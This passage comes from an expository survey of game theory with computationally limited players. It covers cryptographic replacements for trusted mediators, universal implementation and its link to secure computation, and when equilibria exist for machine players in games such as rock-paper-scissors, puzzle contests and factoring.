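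In their introduction, Psomas and colleagues also state the theorem for ordinary Nash equilibria of the ideal game. That version holds for games with fixed, bounded payoffs, where Nash and pseudo-Nash equilibria coincide, but not in general. In the earlier choice between a steady payoff and a long shot, taking the long shot is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. The game contains no ideal devices, so its cryptographic version is the same game, and the theorem's conclusion fails. The formal version avoids this problem because it starts from a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

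### An auction where truthful bidding stops being an equilibrium

Psomas and colleagues use a sealed-bid auction to show how cryptography can disturb an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. It is an equilibrium for all bidders to bid their true values, because a bidder's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Each bidder submits a commitment to a bid. The auctioneer shuffles the commitments before publishing them, so that nobody can tell whose is whose, and later opens them in private. The auctioneer proves that the price is right by publicly opening only the commitment to the second-highest bid, and the winner's name stays secret.

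Suppose three bidders value the item at 10, 8 and 5. Knowing who values it most would help a competitor in later auctions, so the other bidders can also earn a large reward R for naming that person. Their chance of earning R is their chance of naming the right person minus the chance that a random guess would be right.

If the shuffle is perfectly random, the position of the opened commitment reveals nothing about its owner, and truthful bidding is an equilibrium. In practice, the auctioneer generates the shuffle from a short random seed, and a bidder has a tiny chance of working out the shuffle. While everyone bids truthfully, knowing the shuffle doesn't help the bidder, because the opened commitment belongs to the bidder with value 8, not the one with value 10.

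But the bidder with value 8 can bid 1,000, win, pay 10 and lose 2 on the item. The person with value 10 now has the second-highest bid, so the auctioneer opens that person's commitment, and anyone who can undo the shuffle learns the name. If attacking the shuffle improves the chance of naming the right person by 1/2¹⁰⁰, and R is 2¹¹⁰, the attack is worth 1,024 on average, far more than the loss of 2.

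By the replacement theorem, truthful bidding is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, since in polynomially many auctions the attack almost never succeeds. The ordinary equilibrium fails, and this failure is more damaging than in the guessing games because bidders change their bids as well as running an attack in the background. In the guessing games, a player can attack the code and then guess as before.

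But the example works only if R grows with the length of the seed, which seems implausible, because a competitor's name doesn't become more valuable when the auctioneer uses a longer seed. If R is a billion dollars, the same attack is worth less than 10⁻²⁰ dollars on average, and overbidding loses 2. With a fixed reward and a long enough seed, truthful bidding is an equilibrium under the older definitions too.

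### A weaker condition for auctions

Chung, Wu and Shi (2025) study auctions on platforms such as eBay, where the platform itself may cheat, in *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions*. In a second-price auction, the platform could quote the buyer a higher price than it reports to the seller and keep the difference. They begin with an ideal auction run by a trusted party and then replace that party with cryptography.

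Utility-dominated emulation is a condition on payoffs only. Honest play must give everyone the same distribution of payoffs in the real auction as in the ideal one. For every polynomial-time departure from honest play in the real auction, there must be a departure in the ideal auction that earns at least as much on average, to within a negligible amount. The two departures can lead to quite different outcomes. If no departure earns more than honest play in the ideal auction, then no polynomial-time departure in the real auction can gain more than a negligible amount.

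The weaker condition saves a lot of work. Chung and colleagues know of no general-purpose method with full simulation whose total work grows more slowly than the square of the number of buyers. The work in their protocol grows only slightly faster than the number of buyers. They avoid game trees and information sets because they consider them incompatible with computationally limited players, although work on representation shows that theorists can adapt both.

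| | Halpern and colleagues | Psomas and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal game | One finite game with successive moves | Any game between polynomial-time machines | Auction with a trusted party |
| Payoffs | Fixed, and equal in both games | May grow exponentially with n | Item values scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| What each departure needs in the ideal game | A strategy with indistinguishable outcomes | A strategy with indistinguishable outcomes | A strategy that earns at least as much, up to a negligible amount |
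| Who may depart | One player | One player | One player or a coalition |
| Result | Computational Nash equilibrium | Pseudo-Nash equilibrium | No departure gains more than a negligible amount |

An ideal game is useful only if it includes every manipulation that the cryptography can't prevent. On an open platform, for example, the seller or the platform can pose as a buyer and submit fake bids, and encrypting the bids doesn't stop this. Chung and colleagues therefore allow fake bids in the ideal auction. They also prove that no auction can make honest behavior the best strategy both for each buyer and for every coalition of the platform with one or two buyers. This result holds even if a trusted party runs the auction, so better cryptography would not help.

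### When security depends on how people behave

Hiding depends on a mathematical assumption, but some protocols are secure only if most participants follow the rules. Psomas and colleagues give the example of a blockchain, a public record that many computers, called miners, maintain together. Proofs that a blockchain is secure assume that a majority of miners, often measured by computing power, are honest.

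In their example, a miner can do a task quickly for a large reward or slowly for a small one, and the timestamps in the record determine which reward the miner gets. Suppose the quick method earns 10 but costs 12, while the slow method earns 1 and costs nothing. With an ideal record, the miner works slowly and gets 1. In some real blockchains, however, miners can manipulate the timestamps, so the miner can work slowly, claim to have been quick and collect 10.

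A longer key does not help, because the miner isn't breaking a code. Psomas and colleagues conclude that a general transfer theorem cannot cover protocols that rely on assumptions about behaviour, which is what an equilibrium is meant to predict.

The example doesn't quite establish this. A Nash equilibrium considers departures by only one player at a time, and if that player is a small miner, the majority remains honest. A blockchain that guaranteed accurate timestamps under an honest majority would stop that miner from faking them. The replacement theorem would then apply, since it requires security against only one dishonest participant. The prediction fails here because the real record lacks the ideal record's accurate timestamps. The honest-majority assumption itself becomes the problem when one miner, or a group of miners who gain by departing together, controls more than half of the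 computing power.

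## Replacing a trusted mediator and upgrading to faster machines

Representation does not cover games in which computation lowers players' utility. For these games, Halpern and Pass instead compare players who use a mediator, a trusted party that takes their messages and sends back recommendations or results, with players who can talk only to each other.

The mediator is a machine added to the machine game of the second view. At each stage, every player's machine sends the mediator a message, which may be empty. The mediator replies to each player, and the players' machines may then act. A machine's complexity can now depend on the messages it reads as well as on its type and coin tosses. A mediator that only forwards messages between players gives them private channels to one another, so the same model covers players who have no trusted party.

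### Why players may not report everything

The revelation principle is one of the main tools for designing auctions and other mechanisms. It says that any equilibrium outcome players can reach with some mediator, they can also reach by truthfully reporting their types to a mediator. The new mediator works out what each player's machine would have done with the reported type and tells the players how to act. Lying to this mediator has the same effect as running the old machine on a false type, which did not benefit the player in the original equilibrium.

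Designers can therefore search only among truthful mechanisms. But the principle does not guarantee that the truthful mechanism is simple, fast or computable, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out. It also assumes that players can report their full types at no cost.

Halpern and Pass give an example where they cannot. Two players each have a string of n bits. The strings are either identical or agree in at most k places, where k is much smaller than n. A player gets 1 for correctly saying whether the strings are identical, provided the player has sent fewer than k + 2 bits, and 0 otherwise.

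Let n be 8 and k be 2. The strings 10110100 and 11001011 agree only in the first position. A mediator who compares the first three bits, 101 and 110, can tell that the strings differ. Three bits are always enough, because two different strings agree in at most two positions. Both players can send three bits, repeat the mediator's answer and get 1, the highest payoff, so this is an equilibrium.

No mediator can make it an equilibrium for players to send all eight bits. A player who does so gets 0 whatever happens next, and would do better to send nothing and guess the likelier answer, which is right at least half the time.

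Nobody lies in this example, so one could rescue the principle by redefining a player's type as the first k + 1 bits. But the designer would then have to work out which part of the information to ask for, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) had made a similar criticism, without using machine games, in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*. They show that collecting complete types at the start can take exponential communication and computation, and that a mechanism with several steps can reduce both to linear by skipping questions that earlier answers have made irrelevant.

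Conitzer's thesis, *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (2006), distinguishes between the work of taking part in a mechanism, running it and designing it. Halpern and Pass's example concerns taking part, but losing the revelation principle can make design harder too. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) studies people who can pretend to be some other types but not all, which can also make the principle fail. When it does, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, even with only two possible outcomes and people who all have the same preferences.

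### Universal implementation

Suppose two players each have a secret number from 1 to 100, with every number equally likely, and both want to know whether the sum is even. They could send their numbers to a mediator, who tells them the answer. Without a mediator, they could tell each other at the same time whether their own numbers are odd or even.

A player uses a mediator honestly by sending the true input and then giving the mediator's reply as the answer. A protocol is a list of machines, one per player, that exchange messages with each other instead. In Halpern and Pass's definition, a protocol is a universal implementation of a mediator if two conditions hold in every game:

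- if honest use of the mediator is an equilibrium, so is running the protocol, except that a player may be able to gain up to a small amount ε by switching;
- for any types, the protocol leads to the same actions with the same probabilities.

The payoffs may depend on computation, and the players may have other information they don't send. Because the definition covers every game, a protocol designer doesn't need to know what the players want.

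The definition excludes protocols that leak information, although it does not mention privacy. Consider a game that pays 1 for the right answer about the sum, or 10 for naming the other player's number instead. With the mediator, a player learns only whether the other number is odd or even. That leaves 50 possibilities, so a guess earns 0.20 on average. Using the mediator honestly earns 1, so it is an equilibrium. If the protocol has the players announce their numbers, each can earn 10 by naming the other's, so following the protocol is not an equilibrium.

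The definition also excludes protocols that let a player corrupt the result. If player 2 speaks second, player 2 can always give a number that makes the sum seem even to player 1. In a game that pays player 2 one point whenever player 1 answers "even", this raises player 2's average payoff from 0.5 to 1. Lying to the mediator gains player 2 nothing, because player 2 doesn't know whether player 1's number is odd or even.

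Some leaks matter only if computation is costly. Suppose a mediator gives player 2 the product of two large primes, while the protocol reveals the primes themselves. If computation were free, player 2 could factor the product, so the leak would make no difference. But if naming the primes adds 1 to player 2's utility and factoring subtracts 2, player 2 names them only when the protocol reveals them.

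Running the protocol must also reduce a player's payoff by no more than using the mediator does. If the result is worth 3, and using the mediator subtracts 1 while running the protocol subtracts 5, players will use the mediator but not the protocol. If players prefer to save even a single step, the protocol must be the fastest possible for its task, which computer scientists have proved for very few algorithms.

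Halpern and Pass deal with this by measuring computation coarsely, for instance by assigning no cost to the first T steps. They also suggest giving use of the mediator the same computation cost as running the protocol. A coarse measure is reasonable for a protocol that takes a fraction of a second, but when the protocol is slow, either assumption removes a cost that players might care about.

### The link with secure computation

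As in the replacement theorem, a protocol is secure if every attack on it has a simulator, which here gets the same results using only the mediator. The simulator must also produce a convincing record of what the attacker would have seen. The usual definition compares only worst-case running times and requires the simulator's to be at most polynomially longer than the attacker's.

That is too loose if every step has a cost. Suppose an attack takes 10 steps in almost every run but a million steps in one run in a million, for an average of about 11. Its simulator might take a million steps every time. At 0.001 per step, the attack costs about 0.011 on average and the simulator costs 1,000. The attack could then be profitable even though the matching departure from honest use of the mediator is not.

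Micali and Pass introduced a stricter standard, precise secure computation, in 2006. It compares the simulator's running time with the attacker's in each run. If the simulator produces a record of a run in which the attacker took t steps, the simulator may take at most p(n, t) steps, where n is the length of the inputs. For example, p(n, t) might be 2t.

Halpern and Pass prove that a strengthened form of universal implementation is essentially equivalent to a slightly weakened form of precise secure computation. The weakened form allows a different simulator for each distribution of inputs and for each test used to distinguish the attack from the simulation. It also allows the simulator to exceed its time limit with a small probability.

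The stronger form of universal implementation adds a condition about staying out. If doing nothing is a player's best response when the others use the mediator, it must also be a best response, to within ε, when the others run the protocol. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- players can choose any Turing machine that halts, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1;
- no player prefers to compute more;
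- only a machine that does nothing has complexity 0;
- honest play has the same fixed complexity with the mediator and with the protocol.

Halpern and Pass also assume that the protocol treats a player who sends nothing as having an empty input when they derive universal implementation from security, and that copying a result adds no computation cost when they derive security from universal implementation. The theorem also covers groups of players who deviate together, controlled by a single machine.

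The theorem requires a protocol to preserve an equilibrium only if honest use of the mediator would still be an equilibrium if the players had faster computers. To see why, suppose a protocol is secure with an error of 0.01 and honest play earns 0.50, but some attack earns 0.60.

1. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, we can turn the attacker's payoff into a test that outputs 1 with that probability. The attack makes the test output 1 in 60 percent of runs.
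2. Because the protocol is secure, some simulator that uses the mediator makes the test output 1 in at least 59 percent of runs.
3. The test calculates the payoff as if the simulator had taken only as many steps as the attacker. In fact it may take up to twice as many, so it may really earn less than 0.50.
4. On a computer that ran the simulator twice as fast, it would earn at least 0.59. Honest use of the mediator would then not be an equilibrium.

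This contradicts the requirement about faster computers, so no such attack exists.

For the other direction, suppose the protocol is not secure. Some attack makes a test output 1 in half of all runs, but no simulator using a comparable amount of computation does so in more than 30 percent of runs. Halpern and Pass turn the test into a game. A player who does nothing gets a payoff of 0.30. A player who submits a record of a run gets a payoff equal to the probability that the test outputs 1, or 0 if the player has computed much more than the attacker.

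Nobody can earn more than 0.30 with the mediator, so doing nothing is a best response. When the protocol replaces the mediator, the attack earns 0.50, so a player who would have ignored the mediator joins the protocol in order to attack. This violates the condition about staying out. If the attack is to do nothing, the proof needs a slightly different game.

The theorem lets game theorists use protocols that cryptographers have already built. With ten players, for example, known protocols can replace a mediator for any function that is efficient to compute. These protocols have no error against groups of up to three players, as long as we measure computation coarsely. Two-player protocols generally rely on cryptographic assumptions and have a small error. Halpern and Pass prove a second version of the theorem for these protocols, in which players have limited computing power and the error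 is negligible.

### When only some games matter

The equivalence shows that if a protocol has to work in every game, rational players are no easier to protect against than malicious ones, who attack whether or not it benefits them. This is because some games reward players for breaking the protocol. Designers can benefit from assuming that players are rational if they consider only games that resemble their own situation.

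In many situations, for example, players can punish a cheat by refusing to deal with them again. Suppose honest play pays 0.5, successful cheating pays at most 1 and a player caught cheating gets 0. A protocol that catches half of all cheating is then good enough, because cheating earns at most 0.5 on average. If honest play pays β and punishment leaves a cheat with α, the protocol must catch cheating with probability at least

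(1 − β) / (1 − α).

For β = 0.9 and α = 0, this is only 10 percent. Such protocols can be more efficient than those that make cheating impossible.

Punishment also helps when two players both want the result of a computation. For many functions, no secure protocol can guarantee that either both players get the result or neither does, because one player may quit as soon as they have it. If the other player can punish quitting, a protocol that allows quitting is enough.

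Players who dislike computing may not need the threat of punishment to keep them from quitting. They can release the result gradually, so that if one player quits, both can still finish with a similar amount of extra work. The player who quits then gets nothing from it but more computing. This works if players care more about getting the result than about wasting the other's time.

If players dislike computing, we may also no longer need to ignore negligible gains. Following the protocol can be an exact equilibrium if players dislike the computing in each attempt to break a code more than they value its average gain.

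These shortcuts require the designer to know something about the players' payoffs. For example, a protocol that catches 10 percent of cheating will not deter someone who plans to disappear after one deal.

### New equilibria without the mediator

Universal implementation preserves only the equilibrium in which players use the mediator honestly, and new equilibria can appear, as in the coded envelope game. In the game with secret numbers, the players can agree to announce their full numbers and then name each other's numbers. Each gets 10, the highest payoff, so this is an equilibrium. The players cannot do this with the mediator, who reveals only whether the sum is even.

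Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali proposed a stronger standard, perfect implementation, which matches the strategies in the two games one to one and keeps all payoffs the same. This rules out new equilibria. But Halpern and Pass note that it needs special devices that players cannot build under standard assumptions about computers and networks.

### Equilibria that survive faster computers

A new computer can change a player's best choice even if nothing else about the game changes. Let C(M, v) be the complexity of machine M on an old computer, where v is everything the machine reads, including its coin tosses and messages. Let C′ be the complexity on a new computer. Halpern and Pass call C′ at most a p-speedup of C if, for every M and v,

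C′(M, v) ≤ C(M, v) ≤ p(C′(M, v)).

The new computer is never slower, and p limits how much faster it can be. For a computer up to twice as fast, p(t) = 2t. (Halpern and Pass describe this case with the constant function 2, but that would mean that no machine on the old computer could have a complexity above 2.)

An equilibrium is p-robust if it remains an equilibrium after every such speed-up. An approximate version allows gains of up to ε.

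In the primality game with 100-bit numbers, the payoff is 2 for a correct answer and 1 for giving up. Suppose the player's test takes 4 steps. There is no penalty for running up to 2 steps, but a longer run reduces the payoff by 2.

| Computer | Steps for the test | Earnings from the test | Earnings from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |
| One-third faster | 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 |
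| Twice as fast | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Giving up is an equilibrium on the old computer and remains one if the computer becomes a third faster. It is not robust to a doubling of speed, because the player should then run the test. On the fastest computer, running the test is robust to any further speed-up, because computation no longer reduces the player's payoff, which is already the highest possible.

A robust equilibrium must also hold under uneven upgrades, in which only one player gets a new computer or only some programs run faster. Suppose two players can each drop out and take 0.75, or run a 4-step program in a race for a prize of 2, which they split if they tie. If both race, each gets 1, so neither wants to drop out. If player 2 then buys a computer that is twice as fast, player 1 will lose the race and should drop out.

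When computation doesn't affect players' utilities, every equilibrium is robust to faster machines. A speed-up changes neither the players' types nor what any machine does with them, so every machine profile gives the same payoffs as before and no player has a new reason to switch. Halpern and Pass also show that, in this case, replacing the mediator with any perfectly secure protocol, meaning one whose simulators make no errors, preserves the equilibrium of honest play without any condition on running times.

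## Whether an equilibrium exists when players are machines

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when each player has finitely many strategies and can mix them without penalty. The payoff of a mixed strategy is then the average of the payoffs of the strategies in it. If rock and paper are both best replies, so is every mixture of the two, and players can adjust their mixtures until none wants to switch. A game in which players choose machines may have no equilibrium, either because a player has infinitely many machines to choose from or because a machine that tosses coins is penalized more or takes longer than one that doesn't.

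### When tossing a coin has a price

Halpern and Pass give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. A machine that always makes the same move has complexity 1, a machine that tosses coins has complexity 2, and a player's utility is the score minus the complexity.

Suppose one player's machine tosses coins. Its expected score is an average of what the three fixed moves would score against the same opponent, so at least one fixed move scores as well. Switching to that move saves 1, so a machine that tosses coins is never a best reply. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to use fixed moves, but then a player who isn't winning would do better by switching to the move that beats the opponent's. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

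The argument works for any surcharge on coin tossing, however small. (Halpern and Pass have the player switch to the move that beats the opponent's most likely one, which isn't always the best reply. Against 40 percent rock, 21 percent paper and 39 percent scissors, paper averages 0.01 and rock 0.18.) With a small surcharge, though, the game still has an approximate equilibrium. If both players choose each move a third of the time, either can gain only the surcharge by switching, so a surcharge of 0.001 leaves them in an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.001.

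An equilibrium can fail to exist even when coin tosses have no separate cost. In one variant, the coins are fair, the first 10,000 steps of any computation are free, and further steps have a cost. A machine that always stops within T steps uses at most T tosses, so it makes each move with probability m/2ᵀ for some whole number m. No power of 2 is divisible by 3, so m/2ᵀ can't equal 1/3.

A machine without a time limit can play each move with probability exactly one third. It tosses two coins and plays rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it starts again. This takes fewer than three tosses on average, but there is always a small chance that the machine runs past 10,000 steps and is penalised. Some fixed move scores at least as well and is never penalised, so in an equilibrium neither machine can ever run past 10,000 steps. Because fixed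 moves carry no penalty, the machines' moves must also form an equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which requires exact thirds. A machine that always stops within 10,000 steps cannot produce exact thirds, so the game has no equilibrium.

In practice this hardly matters. If a machine plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, its opponent can gain an average of only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ by always playing paper.

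### A fixed limit on steps

In their 2015 paper on the non-existence of equilibria, Halpern and colleagues describe a game in which computation doesn't reduce a player's payoff, but each player's machine can run for at most T steps, where T is a fixed number above 2. Printing a character takes one step, and so does tossing a coin, even a biased one. Alice's and Bob's machines each print a 0 or a 1. Alice wins a point from Bob if the digits match and loses one to him if they differ. The machines then print as many more characters as they can, and the player whose machine prints more wins a point from the other.

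With T = 10, a machine with a built-in digit can print nine further characters, while a machine that tosses a coin for its digit can print only eight. Suppose Alice's machine tosses a coin. If Bob isn't certain to win the printing contest, he can guarantee a win by building in his better digit and printing nine characters. If he is certain to win it, Alice can build in her own better digit, print nine characters and at least tie. So one of them has a reason to switch, and the same holds if Bob's machine tosses a coin. If neither machine tosses a coin, both digits are fixed, and whoever loses the first point can win it by changing digits.

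In every case, one player can gain at least one point, so there isn't even an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 1. Limiting the number of states, which would leave only finitely many machines, doesn't help. The game would have an equilibrium again if the players could toss a coin beforehand to choose between two machines with different built-in digits. Both machines would print nine characters, and nobody could gain. The equilibria of finite automata that follow from Nash's theorem rely on this kind of mixing before the game.

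### Puzzles of increasing difficulty

Free mixing does not guarantee an equilibrium if players have infinitely many machines to choose from. In the largest-integer game, both players name a whole number and the larger number wins. This game has no equilibrium because a player can always name a larger number. Polynomial-time players could face the same problem if the rules allowed answers too long for them to write down. Halpern and colleagues wanted an example with short answers and payoffs that are quick to compute, so they replaced the numbers with puzzles.

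Let L be log₂ n, rounded up. In game Gₙ, both players see the same L puzzles. For puzzle i, chance draws a random string x of i × L bits and shows the players f(x), where f is a one-way function. A player solves the puzzle by finding any string that f maps to f(x). Halpern and colleagues give 1 to the player who solves more puzzles and 0 to both players in a tie. Since the game is zero-sum, the loser gets −1.

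For n = 1,024 there are ten puzzles, and the work needed to try every string grows as follows:

| Puzzle | Bits in the hidden string | Strings to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | n, about 10³ |
| 2 | 20 | n², about 10⁶ |
| 3 | 30 | n³, about 10⁹ |
| 10 | 100 | n¹⁰, about 10³⁰ |

For any fixed i, a polynomial-time machine can solve puzzle i by trying every string. But larger games have more puzzles, so a machine with a fixed polynomial limit eventually faces puzzles that it can't solve. The proof that there is no equilibrium goes like this:

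1. Suppose two machines are in equilibrium. For some r, both run for at most nʳ steps once n is large.
2. Each machine has only a tiny chance of solving any puzzle from number 60r onwards, because f is one-way. Even added together, these chances come to less than 1/n³ʳ, so neither machine is likely to solve more than 60r puzzles.
3. In a zero-sum game, at least one player averages 0 or less. That player can switch to a machine that solves the first 60r + 1 puzzles by trying every string. This takes fewer than n^(60r+2) steps, which is still polynomial.
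4. The new machine wins almost every time, so switching gains almost 1.

There is still no equilibrium if players ignore negligible gains, or even gains up to a fixed ε below 1 (an ε-equilibrium), because the gain from switching machines is close to the whole prize. Halpern and colleagues extend the claim to larger values of ε, but only with larger prizes. This is because, with these payoffs, two identical machines average 0 each and neither player can gain more than 1.

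The proof also needs a stronger function than an ordinary one-way function, although the paper's abstract mentions nothing stronger. Puzzle i has only about i × log₂ n bits, so a running time polynomial in n is exponential in the puzzle's length. Halpern and colleagues therefore assume that, for long enough k-bit inputs, any machine that runs for at most 2^(k/30) steps inverts the function with probability below 1/2^(k/10). For k = 300, a machine would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success after about 1,000 steps. Multiplying primes does not qualify, because known methods factor long numbers in much less than exponential time. But the assumption follows from one already made in cryptography by Wee (2005).

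When players have unlimited time, solving every puzzle is an equilibrium of this game. Limiting them to polynomial time removes this equilibrium because there is no largest polynomial.

### When no machine can play a best reply

A player may have no best reply even if there is no limit on how long machines can run. In *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) studied infinitely repeated games in which each round counts for less than the one before. They proved that in many of these games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some Turing machines have no best reply that a Turing machine can play.

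This can happen if all computer programs are numbered and the opponent treats a player's move in round k as a prediction about program k. Cooperating means that the program won't output 1, and defecting means that it won't output 0. The opponent runs all the programs, a few steps per round, and defects forever once a program's output contradicts a prediction. Suppose the opponent also makes up for any difference in what the two moves earn, so that only wrong predictions affect the player's total payoff.

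A player would do best by never making a wrong prediction, but no Turing machine can do this. If one could, somebody could write a program that works out the machine's prediction about that program and then makes that prediction false. A player can improve any machine by correcting the first prediction that gets it punished, but the improved machine will still make a mistake later. Because later rounds count for less, a machine that stores enough correct predictions can come as close to the best payoff as we like.

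This doesn't rule out an equilibrium, since two machines that always defect are still best replies to each other in the prisoner's dilemma. But it goes further than the result of Chen and colleagues about polynomial-time opponents, where a simple machine could play the best reply and the difficulty was finding that machine.

### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

A finite game with free computation has an equilibrium that machines can play, as long as a machine can compute the payoffs and the probabilities of the types. The proof uses the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem to get from an equilibrium in real numbers to one in computable numbers.

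That theorem applies to real closed fields, which are ordered number systems in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers and the computable numbers are real closed fields, but the fractions aren't, since 2 has no square root among them. If a finite list of polynomial conditions has coefficients in a real closed field and a solution in a larger one, it also has a solution in the smaller one. The argument does not show how to find the equilibrium.

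An equilibrium also exists when computation is costly, provided that randomizing adds no cost. Halpern and Pass start with a finite set of deterministic machines and let players choose among them at random, with each player incurring only the cost of the machine they run. Choosing a machine is then a move in an ordinary finite game whose payoffs include the cost of computing, so Nash's theorem applies. If types and payoffs are again finite and computable, machines can play the resulting equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, each player would choose one of the three fixed machines at random and incur a cost of 1, and neither could gain by switching.

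Halpern and Pass mention an interpretation by Aumann that may make it seem less odd to assign a computation cost to everything except coin tosses. In this interpretation, nobody tosses coins. Each player uses a fixed machine, and the probabilities describe what the others believe about which machine it is. This suits a single meeting between strangers better than a long series of games, in which an opponent would soon learn a fixed move.

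Players who accept an ε-equilibrium need less randomness. Halpern and Pass use a result by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), who showed that every finite game has an ε-equilibrium in which players mix only a few actions, with simple fractions as probabilities. The number they mix depends on 1/ε and on the logarithm of the number available, so only a modest amount of randomisation has to be free.

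*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) connects this saving to cryptography. In n rounds of matching pennies, players with unlimited computing power would normally toss a fresh coin in every round. Polynomial-time players need only n^δ tosses, for any δ above 0, if and only if one-way functions exist. With δ = 1/2, they need 1,000 tosses for a million rounds, if a million is large enough for the theorem to apply. No player can then gain more than 1/nᵏ by changing strategy, for any positive k. The players stretch a few tosses into a long pseudorandom sequence, which a polynomial-time opponent can't predict.

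In *On the existence of Nash Equilibrium in games with resource-bounded players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2019) kept both non-existence results from their earlier paper. They also showed that if players can use any Turing machine, with no time limit, every computational game has an ε-Nash equilibrium, including the puzzle game. The new version allowed payoffs to grow or shrink polynomially with n, whereas the earlier one kept them between fixed bounds.

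The positive result makes sense because each game in the sequence is finite. Given n, a machine with unlimited time can search profiles of mixed strategies with rational probabilities until it finds one in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If all players search in the same order, they find the same profile, and each plays their own part. ε can also shrink as the games get larger, for example as 1/2ⁿ.

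### Payoffs that shrink with time

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) prove in *All Games Have Equilibria* that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if we relax the standard rule that the probability of getting some outcome from an infinite list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. In the largest-integer game, a player can then spread probability over all whole numbers so thinly that each has probability 0. Any particular number will almost certainly be smaller than the opponent's, so naming a larger one doesn't help. But no machine can play this mixture, because a machine that produces each number with probability 0 almost never produces a number at all.

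Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, use a method that machines can carry out, in which a player's payoff shrinks with every step of computation. If the payoff would be u without any computing, a player who takes t steps receives

(1 − d)ᵗ × u,

where d is the player's discount rate. A faster computer means a lower d, because each step takes less time. With d equal to one in a million, a prize of 100 is worth about 37 after a million steps and about 0.0000002 after 20 million.

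In their version of the largest-integer game, the larger number earns 100 and a tie earns 50 each, but these payoffs shrink as players take longer to write their numbers. Suppose both players write numbers so long that each takes 20 million steps. Their payoffs are then close to 0. A player who switches to a shorter number finishes sooner but loses. Winning requires a number at least as long, and by the time it is written the prize is almost worthless. Neither player can gain more than about a ten-millionth of a point by switching, so this is very nearly an equilibrium.

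Fortnow and Santhanam prove that when payoffs are discounted for the time spent computing, every two-player game with bounded payoffs has an approximate equilibrium, even if each player has infinitely many actions. With discount rates d₁ and d₂, neither player can gain more than d₁ + d₂ by switching machines. After enough steps, any payoff is worth almost nothing, so a player gains almost nothing from a machine that computes for longer. Only finitely many patterns of behaviour are possible before that point, so Nash's theorem applies to mixtures of them.

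Payoffs must be bounded for this to work. If naming the number i earned a player 2ⁱ, the reward would grow much faster than the time needed to write i, and the player would always want to name a larger number.

They also study the limit as computers become faster and both rates approach 0. In a uniform equilibrium, no player gains in this limit by switching to any other fixed strategy. Such an equilibrium exists if payoffs are bounded and computable. In the largest-integer game, both players' payoffs approach 0 in every uniform equilibrium.

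However, a player with a much faster computer can do better. If one player's rate is one in a million and the other's is one in a trillion, the faster player can write a number with a billion digits and still keep 99.9 percent of the prize. The slower player would need a billion steps to beat that number, and by then the prize would be worth nothing.

### Equilibrium and the difficulty of factoring

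Fortnow and Santhanam apply the same model to a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to factor it into primes. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, before discounting. If computation time didn't reduce payoffs, Bob would always win. Alice's discount rate is d and Bob's is dᶜ, where c is greater than 1, so Bob can take polynomially more steps than Alice for a similar proportional loss in payoff.

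If polynomial-time machines can factor almost all numbers from any source that Alice can quickly draw from, then for large enough c, Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average for some such source, then for every c there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice wins. Alice sends a long random number, and Bob gives up at once. When d is one in a million, the number has about 50,000 binary digits. Writing it reduces Alice's payoff by only about 5 percent, and this loss disappears as d approaches 0.

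The proof assumes that factoring is hard. If a strategy earned Bob noticeably more than giving up, it would have to find the factors quickly in a fair share of cases. Someone could then turn that strategy into a fast factoring program, which contradicts the assumption. So whether Alice can win depends on an open question in the theory of computation, even though the game has no built-in input size.

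Even if factoring is hard, Bob still wins in another uniform equilibrium, in which he plans to factor any number Alice sends, no matter how long it takes. Alice then can't win with any number, so she may as well send 2, which Bob factors instantly. Fortnow and Santhanam reply that Alice moves first and can choose the equilibrium that suits her. They also consider a stricter definition, in which Bob can switch to a different machine for each discount rate. Bob then wins even if factoring is hard, by using a machine that stores the factors of every number Alice might send. The size of that machine grows exponentially as d falls, which suggests that this definition is too strict.

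### Why the results don't conflict

When a computational game represents a finite game, the transfer theorem of Halpern, Pass and Seeman shows that any Nash equilibrium of the finite game gives a computational Nash equilibrium of the computational game. The puzzle game has no computational Nash equilibrium, so it cannot represent any finite game.

The puzzle game fails the requirement that, for each departure, the finite game has a strategy that mimics it. Suppose the puzzle game did represent a finite game, and take an equilibrium of the finite game. It translates into two machines that both run in at most nʳ steps for some r. Either player could depart by solving 60r + 1 puzzles, and would then win almost every time. The finite game would need strategies that mimic these departures, so each player would have a reply that almost always beats the other's equilibrium strategy. No reply can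 improve on a player's equilibrium payoff, so both players would already have to be winning almost every time, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

Whether an attacker has n² steps or n²⁰ makes almost no difference in the coded envelope game, but it matters a great deal in the puzzle game, where there is always another puzzle that could be solved with a somewhat larger polynomial number of steps. A single puzzle with an n-bit answer would not cause this problem, as the inversion game shows.

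### A defective definition or a real arms race

Halpern and Pass regard the possible lack of an equilibrium as a feature of their theory. They think taking computation into account should make theorists rethink basic concepts, and they add that an ε-equilibrium can still give players useful guidance. This is convincing for rock-paper-scissors with a small surcharge, where players lose very little by choosing each move a third of the time. But an ε-equilibrium doesn't help with the printing contest or the puzzle game, where some player can always gain about a whole prize by deviating.

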